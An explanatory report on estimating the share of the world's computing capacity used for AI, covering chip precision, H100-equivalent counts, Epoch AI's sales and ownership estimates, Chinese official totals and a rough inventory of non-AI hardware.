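# The Share of the World's Computing Capacity Devoted to AI

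## What counts as computing capacity and as AI use

The share of the world's computing capacity devoted to AI is the fraction of all computing hardware that trains AI models (builds them from data) or runs finished models for users (inference). The rest includes the servers behind websites, email and bank records, as well as personal computers, phones and games consoles. No statistical agency publishes this fraction, so researchers estimate it from chip sales, device inventories, factory output and electricity use. Their estimates differ widely, partly because the data is limited, but much of the difference comes from researchers measuring different things under the same name.

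AI's share of computing capacity depends on what counts as AI use, what counts as computing capacity, and the unit of measurement. To measure AI use, an analyst can count AI chips, which are data-centre processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The analyst can instead count AI work on any chip. Total capacity might include only data centres, or every device with a processor. The unit might be chips, operations per second, watts, dollars or hours of machine time.

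The sensible definition depends on who will use the number. Forecasters want to know how much further AI could grow by taking over existing hardware. If AI uses a small share of the hardware suited to it, developers could expand for a while by outbidding other users, but if AI already uses most of that hardware, growth has to come from new chips. Regulators want to know how much computing a rule would affect. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can steer AI through its hardware, and recommends exempting small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from such controls. For that purpose, counting high-end chips is more useful than counting phones. Energy planners need to know how much power each site uses. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, one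 AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and AI data centres had reached tens of gigawatts of power capacity by late 2025.

### Operations per second and precision

Engineers rate a processor by the number of operations it could perform each second at full load. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and a combined multiply-and-add counts as two under the usual convention, which Epoch AI follows. The unit for operations on numbers with a fractional part is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s, and an exaFLOP/s is a million teraFLOP/s.

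A chip's peak performance can be calculated from its specifications without running a program. In *peak FLOPS*, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood does this for the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The chip has 528 tensor cores, which are circuits that only multiply and add grids of numbers. Each core performs 1,024 operations per clock tick on 16-bit numbers, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second. Multiplying these three numbers gives a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s.

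That result holds only at 16 bits. Precision is the number of bits used to store each number. Shorter numbers need less storage and less circuitry to process, and as a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the speed. Many scientific simulations need 64 bits, but AI can use far fewer. Epoch AI describes a shift in common AI formats from 32 bits to 8 or 4. The H100's peak speeds below come from Nvidia's specifications, except the figure for 16-bit work on the ordinary units, which comes from Lockwood's notes on the chip.

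| Precision | Part of the chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Multiple of the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | Ordinary units | 34 | 1 |
| 64 bits | Tensor cores | 67 | 2 |
| 32 bits | Ordinary units | 67 | 2 |
| 16 bits | Ordinary units | 134 | 4 |
| 16 bits | Tensor cores | 989 | 29 |
| 8 bits | Tensor cores | 1,979 | 58 |

Nvidia's spec sheet lists 1,979 at 16 bits and 3,958 at 8 bits. Those figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the multiplication when enough of a model's numbers are zero. The chip does no extra arithmetic in that mode, so analysts normally halve the figures to get the "dense" speed. Without this correction, estimates of AI's capacity would be twice as high.

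One H100 can therefore count as 34 or 1,979 trillion operations per second, a factor of 58, and lower precision explains only part of the gap. Going from 32 bits on the ordinary units to 8 bits on the tensor cores makes the chip about 30 times faster. Halving the precision twice accounts for a factor of four of that, and the switch to tensor cores accounts for the remaining factor of 7.4.

Most ordinary processors have no equivalent of that switch. Their arithmetic units have a fixed width, so a unit that holds sixteen 32-bit numbers holds sixty-four 8-bit ones, and the gain is at most about fourfold. Intel (2022) gives 64 operations per cycle for each core of a server processor at 32 bits and 256 at 8 bits. Measured gains can be smaller. ServeTheHome, a server hardware review site, got a little over twice the throughput on AMD's Milan processors, compared with three to four times on chips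 with special 8-bit instructions. The exception is a matrix unit called AMX, which Intel added to its fourth generation of Xeon server processors. With AMX, a core reaches 2,048 operations per cycle at 8 bits, which is 32 times its 32-bit speed and about the same increase as on the H100.

The effect on a share is large. In a hypothetical room with one H100 and ten 56-core Intel processors, assumed to run at two billion cycles a second, the processors together manage about 72 teraFLOP/s at 32 bits, and the H100 has 48% of the room's capacity. At 8 bits, the H100's share is 87% if the processors don't use AMX and 46% if they do. Since older server processors lack AMX, an 8-bit comparison will usually give AI a much bigger share than a 32-bit one.

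### The H100-equivalent

AI chips come in dozens of models that differ in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. An Amazon Trainium2 equals about two-thirds of an H100e. For chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI's companion database, *AI Chip Owners*, uses the 16-bit speed instead. A million H100e is roughly 2,000 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits.

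Epoch AI chose 8-bit precision because it understands that inference and the training runs of major laboratories now widely use it. It adds that the choice seldom matters, because peak speed usually scales inversely with the number of bits. That is a fair assumption when comparing AI chips with each other, but not when comparing them with other hardware, as the room of Intel processors shows. Calculating AI's share of the world's computing capacity requires comparing AI chips with other hardware.

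Epoch AI itself describes H100e as an "imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper". Nvidia's H100 and H200, for example, both count as one H100e, but the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, points out that the H200 runs AI models better because it has the same logic die with more and faster memory. Newer chips also have a 4-bit mode, which the H100 lacks and an 8-bit measure does not count. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 9,000 dense teraFLOP/s at 4 bits for Nvidia's B200.

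Because of these omissions, H100e totals probably understate how fast AI hardware is gaining in practical value, at least for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks). In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that includes memory and communication between chips. *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times.

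Even the published specifications are uncertain for some chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites published 16-bit speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B ranging from 280 to 400 teraFLOP/s. Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for the later 910C, so the documentation assumes it is twice the chip's 16-bit speed.

Measuring AI's share in watts or dollars avoids the question of precision but creates other problems. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* puts the total at about 1,370 watts once the chip's share of ordinary processors, networking and cooling is included. Dividing chip watts by the electricity use of whole data centres would therefore understate AI's share by roughly half. Prices can mislead because some companies design their own chips and pay something close to production cost. You et al. cite an estimate of about $4,000 for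 a Trainium2, against more than $20,000 for an H100. At those prices, Amazon gets over three times as many 8-bit operations per dollar from a Trainium2 as a buyer gets from an H100, so a share of spending gives Amazon's chips far less weight than a share of capacity would.

### Capacity and use

Capacity is the amount of computing that hardware could do at full load. Most hardware rarely runs at full load, and a phone in a pocket almost never does.

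Suppose the world contains one AI chip and 1,000 phones. The chip can perform 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and each phone can perform 10 trillion. Together the phones can perform 10,000 trillion, so the AI chip has 2,000 trillion out of 12,000 trillion, or 17% of the world's capacity.

Suppose the chip serves an AI model all day at half its peak speed, averaging 1,000 trillion operations per second. Each phone runs at full speed for 1% of the day, about 14 minutes, on tasks unrelated to AI, so the phones together average 100 trillion operations per second. AI's share of the operations performed that day is 1,000 out of 1,100, or 91%.

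A third way to measure the share is by hours of machine time. The chip is busy for 24 hours and the phones for a combined 240, so AI's share is 9%.

All of these percentages are correct. A forecaster might start from the 17%, because it shows that a great deal of capacity is idle, but would then have to ask whether anyone could use it. A thousand phones running on batteries and home networks are a poor substitute for five data-centre chips wired together, even though the two groups have equal capacity on paper. Someone asking what the world's computers are actually used for would want the 91%. The real-world equivalent of that figure is much harder to obtain because it depends on utilisation, the share of its capacity that a machine delivers over time, which few owners publish.

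Sales data measure use even less directly. Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered and ready to install, though it says installation can take weeks or months after that. Its capacity figures therefore include chips that nobody can use yet. It also makes no explicit deduction for chips that owners have retired.

### Borderline cases

Recommendation systems are probably the largest doubtful case. Google and Meta use AI chips to choose the advertisements and posts that people see, and Epoch AI notes that many of these systems now run on large transformers, the type of model behind chatbots. This work is technically AI inference, though a reader who takes "AI" to mean chatbots and image generators may not think of it that way. Neither company discloses how much of its hardware is used for it. An estimate that counts all AI chips as AI capacity includes this work.

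*Testing inference at all system scales*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, treats portable devices running small models as one of three tiers of AI hardware, alongside workstations and data centres. A phone that sorts photographs with a neural network for a few seconds a day does some AI work. Counting the phone's whole capacity as AI would far overstate that work, but a tally of AI chips would leave it out entirely. Only a measure of operations performed can count it accurately.

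There is a better case for counting gaming GPUs, since Sastry and colleagues date the start of the deep learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of graphics processors for training. But they use "AI chips" only for "data center-grade, high-end chips targeted at AI use cases". *Machine learning hardware*, Epoch AI's catalogue of chip specifications, includes a GPU if someone has trained a notable model on it or if a major cloud company rents it out for machine learning. Epoch AI's sales figures cover only dedicated AI chips, so a gaming card that runs a language model in someone's home can qualify for the catalogue but be left out of the sales figures.

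Every AI server also contains ordinary processors, which prepare data and pass work to the AI chips. They add little to the total operations per second. Even a full 56-core Intel processor for each H100, on the assumptions used earlier, would add about 1.5% to the 8-bit total, or 12% with AMX. They matter more in a count of machines doing AI work. Intel estimated that its Xeon processors made up 70% of the processor units running AI inference in data centres at the end of 2021. Intel sells these processors, and the figure comes from its own market modelling. It also predates the current build-out and counts a slow processor the same as a fast one. Even so, a good deal of AI work has run on hardware that tallies of AI chips leave out.

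Finally, some AI chips are not used for AI. Nvidia (2022) built the H100 for scientific computing and data analysis as well as for AI. AMD designed its MI300A more for simulation than for AI, and about 44,500 of them went into El Capitan, a US government supercomputer. You and colleagues still include the MI300A in their AI totals. This distorts the totals only slightly, because the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. The precision problem also applies here. An H100 used only for 64-bit climate simulations counts as a full H100e, but it can deliver at most 67 teraFLOP/s for that work, about 3% of the 8-bit speed credited to it.

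## How much AI computing capacity exists and what it is used for

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to Epoch AI, and the total had probably doubled by autumn 2026. Any estimate of AI's share of computing capacity starts from this total. Epoch AI derives the total mostly from company accounts, because few designers publish how many chips they sell.

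### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of that capacity and are the best documented. Epoch AI starts with the revenue Nvidia reports for data-centre computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. It subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, splits the rest between chip models based on what Nvidia's executives told investors, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated average price. It then converts the chip counts to H100e.

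The estimate depends heavily on the assumed price per chip. By this method, Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) brought in about $126 billion, which is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. Epoch AI's model can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hoppers and 3 million of its newer Blackwell chips outside China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Since a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents, using Huang's figures instead would raise the world total by a little under a million H100 equivalents.

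Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue of Broadcom, the chip company that helps design TPUs, arranges their manufacture and sells them to Google. Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was about $20 billion in 2025. Its executives put custom processors at around 65% of that, or $13 billion, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion to Google. Dividing this revenue by the price of a TPU gives the number sold, but TPUs have no list price, so Epoch AI estimates one by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of making each chip. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. The margin could plausibly be from 50% to 65%, which would make the price between $2,000 and about $2,900.

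The evidence for the other designers is thinner, and Amazon's case gives a sense of the possible error. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated, largely from satellite images and company statements about two large sites, that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon put the number at 1.4 million, which Epoch AI now uses. The error was large for Amazon, but a Trainium2 counts as only about two-thirds of an H100e, so the correction removed around 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the world total.

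The figures for Huawei come from outside analysts, whose estimates differ by a factor of four. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 of its Ascend chips and SemiAnalysis about 800,000. Epoch AI favors SemiAnalysis's estimate, which is more detailed. Estimates for AMD rest mainly on the company's statement that its AI chips earned over $5 billion in 2024. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, reports its unit sales. It sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, which add only about 29,000 H100e.

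Where it can, Epoch AI runs these calculations repeatedly with prices, margins and product mixes drawn at random from plausible ranges. It reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. Epoch AI says the top of this range is about twice the bottom for most estimates. The world total should be proportionally less uncertain if the errors are independent, because some will cancel out, but an error common to all of Nvidia's prices would not cancel out.

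Besides gaming GPUs, the count leaves out Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars and the AI chips of Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI describes its research on most of these companies as fairly shallow, but it thinks the missing AI chip families probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI capacity. Meta, for instance, has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.

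Epoch AI never subtracts retired chips, however, which inflates its total. In its quarterly table, chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e, so removing all of them would cut the end-2025 total by only 8%.

### Sold and running

A chip Nvidia has sold may still be in a warehouse or a half-finished data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the running stock by assuming that chips enter service one or two quarters after their sale. A one-quarter delay reduces the total at the end of 2025 from 20 million H100e to about 16 million, and a two-quarter delay reduces it to about 12 million. The reductions are this large because sales are growing so quickly that much of the stock is always new.

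CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may book a sale when a server manufacturer receives the chips, before the servers are assembled and shipped. Some delays also affect the whole industry, as in early 2025, when overheating racks reportedly held up many Blackwell systems for months after delivery.

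Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters but states that detailed evidence is lacking. Even a correct average could mislead. If two-thirds of chips sat in storage for a year and the rest went straight into service, applying a one-year delay to all of them would undercount the number of chips in use, because those installed immediately would come from the latest and largest shipments. For the end of 2025, 16 million seems the better central estimate because CoreWeave had greatly shortened its installation time, but 12 million is hard to rule out.

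### How fast the stock has grown

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the world's stock of AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 17.1 million, and by spring Epoch AI was using a figure of 20 million. Much of the increase reflects later months of data, since the January release covered Nvidia's sales only through October 2025.

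The table below adds up the quarterly estimates Epoch AI compiled in January 2026 and gives the later figure of 20 million for the end of 2025.

| End of year | Cumulative sales since 2022 (million H100e) | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | – |
| 2023 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 2024 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| 2025 | about 20 | 2.9 |

The early multiples are too high because the count starts from zero in 2022 and includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI says these three accounted for under 10% of production at the start of 2024, but in its table they make up about 25% of the H100e sold in the first quarter of that year. For Nvidia and Google alone, the 2024 multiple is about 3.6.

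Epoch AI's best-known growth figure is 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI presents this as growth in total capacity, but it fitted the trend to the capacity sold each quarter. In October 2026, it split the period and found that the capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This is consistent with the earlier figure, since one year of sixfold growth and two years at 2.5 average out to about 3.3 a year. The 2.5 figure is the better guide to the near future because the older one includes a surge that has ended.

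Growth may have slowed further since 2024, though Epoch AI finds the evidence statistically insignificant. The apparent slowdown may be a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had brought in no revenue by the end of July 2026.

Epoch AI updated its sales data on 24 November 2026 and, in the same month, estimated annual growth in 8-bit capacity at 2.6 times. If that growth applies to the stock of about 16 million H100e at the end of September 2025, the stock was about 42 million a year later. Starting instead from sales of around 4 million in the last quarter of 2025, and assuming sales grow 2.5 times a year, gives a total of about 39 million. Roughly 40 million H100e sold by autumn 2026 is therefore a reasonable estimate, though it is extrapolated from growth rates rather than newly counted. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, a little over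 30 million H100e would have been running by then.

### Why inference capacity grew faster

Over the same year, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times on Epoch AI's new index. To produce each piece of text, a chip fetches the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of the task so far. Long tasks make that record larger, and large models have to pass data between many chips, so arithmetic speed is often not the limit. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in SemiAnalysis that long agentic tasks now dominate the traffic AI companies serve.

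H100e does not account for newer chips' additional memory or the larger groups in which they are linked. For example, Nvidia's B200 and B300 each count as about 2.5 H100e, although the B300 has around 100 gigabytes more memory. Nvidia also ships most of its Blackwell chips in racks that link 72 of them, whereas a typical H100 server holds eight.

Faster memory access probably explains less of the gap than one might expect. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips, the rate at which they can read and write data, grew 4.1 times a year to about 70 million terabytes per second at the end of 2025. That rate describes a cumulative total, so it isn't directly comparable with 3.3. Cumulative 8-bit capacity also grew about 4.1 times a year between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Memory size and the links between chips are therefore more likely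 explanations.

### The build-out and its owners

Sales growth of 2.5 times a year reflects both higher spending and better chips. Hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centres for themselves and for cloud customers, have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, after inflation. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5. The match is partly luck, since capital spending also covers buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, but it suggests that sales growth would slow sharply if spending stopped rising. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. Chip analyst Jon Peddie's *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* puts the capital spending planned for 2026 by Alphabet, Google's parent, at $195 billion to $205 billion.

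Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, with around 5 million H100 equivalents, or a quarter of the total. About three-quarters of Google's capacity was in its own TPUs. Meta owned around 10% of the total.

### Who uses the capacity

The companies that own computing capacity are often not the ones that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies, and Google rents out a good deal of what it owns.

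In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI capacity at the end of 2025. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about installation delays, since OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e would be 11% of the total if 16 million were running and 14% if 12 million were. Epoch AI also judged that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of operational capacity. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave figures for each developer. The last column of the table divides the central estimates by a running stock of 16 million H100e.

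| Developer | Capacity in December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval | Share of running stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

Together the developers had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the running stock. If the stock was only 12 million H100e, their share was close to half. These figures are for the capacity available to each developer, including any idle chips.

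The OpenAI estimate is fairly reliable. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the power that each server needs. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending gives almost the same result, 1.64 million H100e. The Anthropic estimate relies mainly on a memo for investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's power capacity.

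The Google DeepMind figure involves much more guesswork. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models accounted for about 35% of the cloud half, mainly through business customers, and 57% of the other half. That averages to 46% of the roughly 3.4 million H100e that Google had running. For Meta's laboratory, Epoch AI assumes a share of between 33% and 80% of the company's own chips, a range it calls "vibe-sy".

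Much of Google's and Meta's remaining capacity goes to recommendation systems, advertising, search and similar products. Epoch AI's central assumptions imply that this work uses about 0.7 million H100e at Google and 0.8 million at Meta, together around a tenth of the world's running stock. That leaves roughly half of all AI capacity with other users. Epoch AI does not break this half down, but says the users probably include smaller developers of language models, companies running models whose weights anyone can download, and groups working on models for images, biology and robotics. Many of them rent from the cloud companies. Some of this half also runs OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on services that the cloud companies sell themselves, and counting it could add up to 5 percentage points to the leading developers' share.

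The leading developers' share has probably risen since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. If both companies quadruple their capacity during 2026 while the world's grows 2.6-fold, their combined share will rise from 18% to about 28% by the end of the year.

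### Training and inference

The split between training and inference is much harder to estimate. The best evidence is about OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing about equally between R&D and inference in 2025, after using more of it for R&D in 2024. These figures cover only the computing that OpenAI itself rents. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add up to 25% to the total, all of it inference. Including it would raise the inference share to as much as about 60%.

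Research and development also includes more than training. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research and development capacity for experiments and a smaller share for the final training runs of the models it released.

Epoch AI notes that most of Anthropic's computing expenses in 2025 went to research and training. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of Google's total computing capacity. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half went to its cloud business, because only a tenth would be left for consumer chatbots, advertising, search and everything else.

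If all five leading developers divided their capacity evenly, as OpenAI did, their research and training would have used very roughly 3 million H100e at the end of 2025, or a fifth of the world's running stock. The true share for training must be higher, by an unknown amount, because other users also train models, and Meta and Google train recommendation systems.

Indirect evidence suggests that inference's share of computing is growing in 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI, and its quarterly spending on computing reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. Because the revenue comes from running models for customers, inference has probably taken a growing part of the computing budget, unless Anthropic's prices or efficiency changed a lot. A reasonable guess is that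 inference makes up half to two-thirds of computing at the leading developers in 2026, but figures some way outside that range would also fit the evidence.

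## How AI capacity compares with all other computing hardware

AI chips with a combined capacity of about 16 million H100e were probably running by the end of 2025. Calculating their share of the world's computing capacity also requires an estimate of the capacity of all other hardware. The most detailed count stops at 2007, and more recent totals either leave out phones and PCs or depend on a guess.

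### Early attempts to count everything

*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2012) adds up the computing hardware in use between 1986 and 2007, drawing on about 300 sources. It counts PCs, servers, supercomputers, games consoles, phones and pocket calculators as general-purpose computers. It also counts application-specific chips: the signal processors in modems and CD players, the microcontrollers in cars and household appliances, and GPUs.

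The world's total computing capacity rose from 7.3×10^14 instructions per second in 1986 to 1.96×10^20 in 2007. General-purpose computers had 41% of the capacity in 1986 but 3% in 2007, when application-specific chips had about 32 times as much. Microcontrollers supplied most of the total until the mid-1990s, when GPUs overtook them. Hilbert and López's earlier paper, *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), gave 6.4×10^18 instructions per second for general-purpose computers alone. Figures for the world's computing capacity in 2007 can therefore differ by a factor of about 30, depending on whether they include application-specific chips.

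This inventory has no category for AI, since the GPUs of 2007 mostly drew images on screens. Researchers have since used it mainly as a starting point for extrapolation. In 2014, Vipul Naik used it to estimate that the world's hardware could perform 10^22 to 10^24 operations per second at full load.

*Global computing capacity*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, rejected Naik's estimate because the world could not have paid for so much hardware. The cheapest hardware in 2015 cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s, or $1 a year if it lasted three years. Maintaining 10^22 FLOP/s would therefore have cost at least $10 trillion a year, around 13% of world output. Naik's upper figure would have cost about 13 times world output.

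AI Impacts then made its own estimate by dividing spending by price. The world spent between $300 billion and $1,500 billion on hardware in 2015, which at $3 per billion FLOP/s would buy 1×10^20 to 5×10^20 FLOP/s. Three years of purchases at that rate give 3×10^20 to 1.5×10^21 FLOP/s. The true figure could be lower, because buyers don't always choose the cheapest hardware and had probably bought less in earlier years. But AI Impacts didn't go below 2×10^20, because Hilbert and López had found that much capacity for 2007.

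The result implies that capacity grew by at most 25% a year after 2007. Before then, general-purpose capacity had grown by 61% a year and application-specific capacity by 86%. Grace (2016), writing for AI Impacts, could not explain the slowdown. A mismatch between the methods seems at least as likely as a real slowdown, because one method adds up instructions in devices and the other divides dollars by the price of floating-point arithmetic. AI Impacts has since marked its page as out of date.

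The affordability argument was sound for 2015, but the limit it sets depends on the price of hardware and the precision of the operations counted. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 can perform about 4×10^22 8-bit operations per second, which is within the range that AI Impacts ruled out in 2015. At $25,000 each, they would have cost $500 billion, less than 1% of a year's world output. At that price, an H100 costs about 37 cents per billion FLOP/s on its ordinary 32-bit units and just over one cent per billion 8-bit operations per second.

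### Official totals and what they leave out

The fullest recent split between AI and other computing comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry. CAICT's *Blue Book on the Advanced Computing and Computing Power Development Index* (2025) multiplies the number of servers shipped worldwide in each of the past six years by their average speed that year, and adds the results. It does the same for AI servers and takes its supercomputer data mainly from the TOP500 list. The total excludes phones, PCs and consoles.

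*Global computing capacity maintains rapid and steady growth in 2026*, by the Chinese market research firm Qianzhan, gives CAICT's later figures for June 2025 but not their numerical precision. The 2023 figures are for 32-bit precision.

| Hardware | 2023 (exaFLOP/s) | June 2025 (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 875 | 3,846 |
| Ordinary servers | 497 | 597 |
| Supercomputers | 25 | 52 |
| Total | 1,397 | 4,495 |
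| AI's share | 63% | 86% |

AI's share was about 50% in 2022. A Chinese server industry report implies a similar world total for 2025, about 4,600 exaFLOP/s. It puts China's capacity at 962 exaFLOP/s, or 21% of the world's, according to *Report: China's total computing capacity ranks second in the world* (Song, 2026).

The 32-bit label on the 2023 figures is misleading, however. An H100 reaches 67 teraFLOP/s on its ordinary 32-bit units, so 875 exaFLOP/s would take 13 million of them. Epoch AI counts only 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2023. Its count leaves out chips sold before 2022, but those were too slow and too few to make up the difference. CAICT more likely started from the 16-bit speed of the tensor cores and halved it. For an H100, that gives 494 teraFLOP/s, so 1.6 million of them would total 790 exaFLOP/s, close to CAICT's figure.

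If so, CAICT compares AI chips' fast matrix circuits with the ordinary arithmetic units of other servers. That's reasonable for measuring capacity for AI work, but it isn't a like-for-like comparison at 32 bits. If both were measured by their ordinary units, 1.6 million H100e would have about 107 exaFLOP/s, or 17% of the total instead of 63%.

China's national figures also differ in what they count. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reported that the industry ministry put the country's capacity at 280 exaFLOP/s at the end of 2024, including 90 exaFLOP/s (32%) for AI. CAICT had put AI's share of Chinese capacity at two-thirds in 2023. The ministry counts computing infrastructure such as data centres, while CAICT adds up all the servers shipped. Their totals for 2023 were 230 and 435 exaFLOP/s, respectively.

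Six months later the official figure for AI was 788 exaFLOP/s, according to the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). China can't have installed almost eight times its existing AI capacity in half a year. The ministry probably switched from 32-bit to 16-bit figures, since CAICT's *Research Report on the Computing Power Economy* (2025) gives 748 exaFLOP/s for March 2025 and labels it as 16-bit. An H100's 16-bit tensor cores are about 15 times as fast as its ordinary 32-bit units, which is more than enough to explain the jump.

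Newer figures for China put AI far ahead of all other computing hardware. *Report: China's AI computing capacity ranks second in the world* (Gao, 2026) gives AI capacity as 1,590 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits at the end of 2025. *China's AI computing capacity reaches 2,592 EFLOPS* (Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports the ministry's figure for the end of September 2026, which was up 146% in a year. In November, the National Data Administration put China's total capacity at 3,100 exaFLOP/s, according to *China's total computing capacity reaches 3.1 million PFLOPS* (TMTPost, 2026). Dividing the September AI figure by this total gives AI a share of 84%. But the two figures come from different agencies, and neither has a stated precision. The share is too high if the total combines 16-bit figures for AI with 32-bit figures for everything else.

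### DeLong's guess for the whole world

In *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs* (May 2026), the economist Brad DeLong tried to include the capacity of every device, and guessed that the world could perform 10^10 TOPS (trillion operations per second) at 8 bits or the equivalent. He assigned 4×10^8 TOPS, or 4%, to data centres and other intensively used machines, and concluded that most of the world's computing capacity is in pockets and on desks.

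DeLong's guess starts from his Mac, which can do about 100 TOPS. He judged it plausible that this was a hundred-millionth of the world total, which would make the total 10^10 TOPS. That is too low, because AI chips alone exceed it. At about 2,000 TOPS each, 20 million H100e have 4×10^10 TOPS, four times DeLong's figure for the whole world and 100 times his figure for intensively used machines. In the same post, DeLong quotes Epoch AI's growth rate for AI chips but doesn't use its count of them.

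He could still be right about idle devices. He thinks intensively used machines do about 80% of the work at any moment, and a larger data-centre total would strengthen that claim. His claim about where most capacity is located is harder to judge without an inventory of devices.

### A rough inventory for the end of 2025

The table below is a new calculation, not a published estimate. The server figures use CAICT's total for June 2025 and Qianzhan's shipment data. Shipments ranged from 12.4 to 14.9 million a year between 2021 and 2025, or roughly 80 million over six years. The device counts and speeds for phones, PCs, gaming GPUs and consoles are round assumptions, chosen to span what seems plausible. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, and totals are in exaFLOP/s or the 8-bit equivalent.

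| Hardware | Number in use | Speed of each, 32 bits | Speed of each, 8 bits | Total, 32 bits | Total, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 5–7 billion | 0.3–1 | 2–10 | 1,500–7,000 | 10,000–70,000 |
| PCs | 1.5 billion | 0.5–2 | 2–10 | 750–3,000 | 3,000–15,000 |
| Gaming GPUs | 200–300 million | 6–12 | 40–100 | 1,200–3,600 | 8,000–30,000 |
| Consoles | 200–300 million | 4–5 | 8–20 | 800–1,500 | 1,600–6,000 |
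| Ordinary servers | 80 million | 7.5 | 15–83 | 600 | 1,200–6,600 |
| All non-AI hardware | | | | 4,850–15,700 | 23,800–127,600 |
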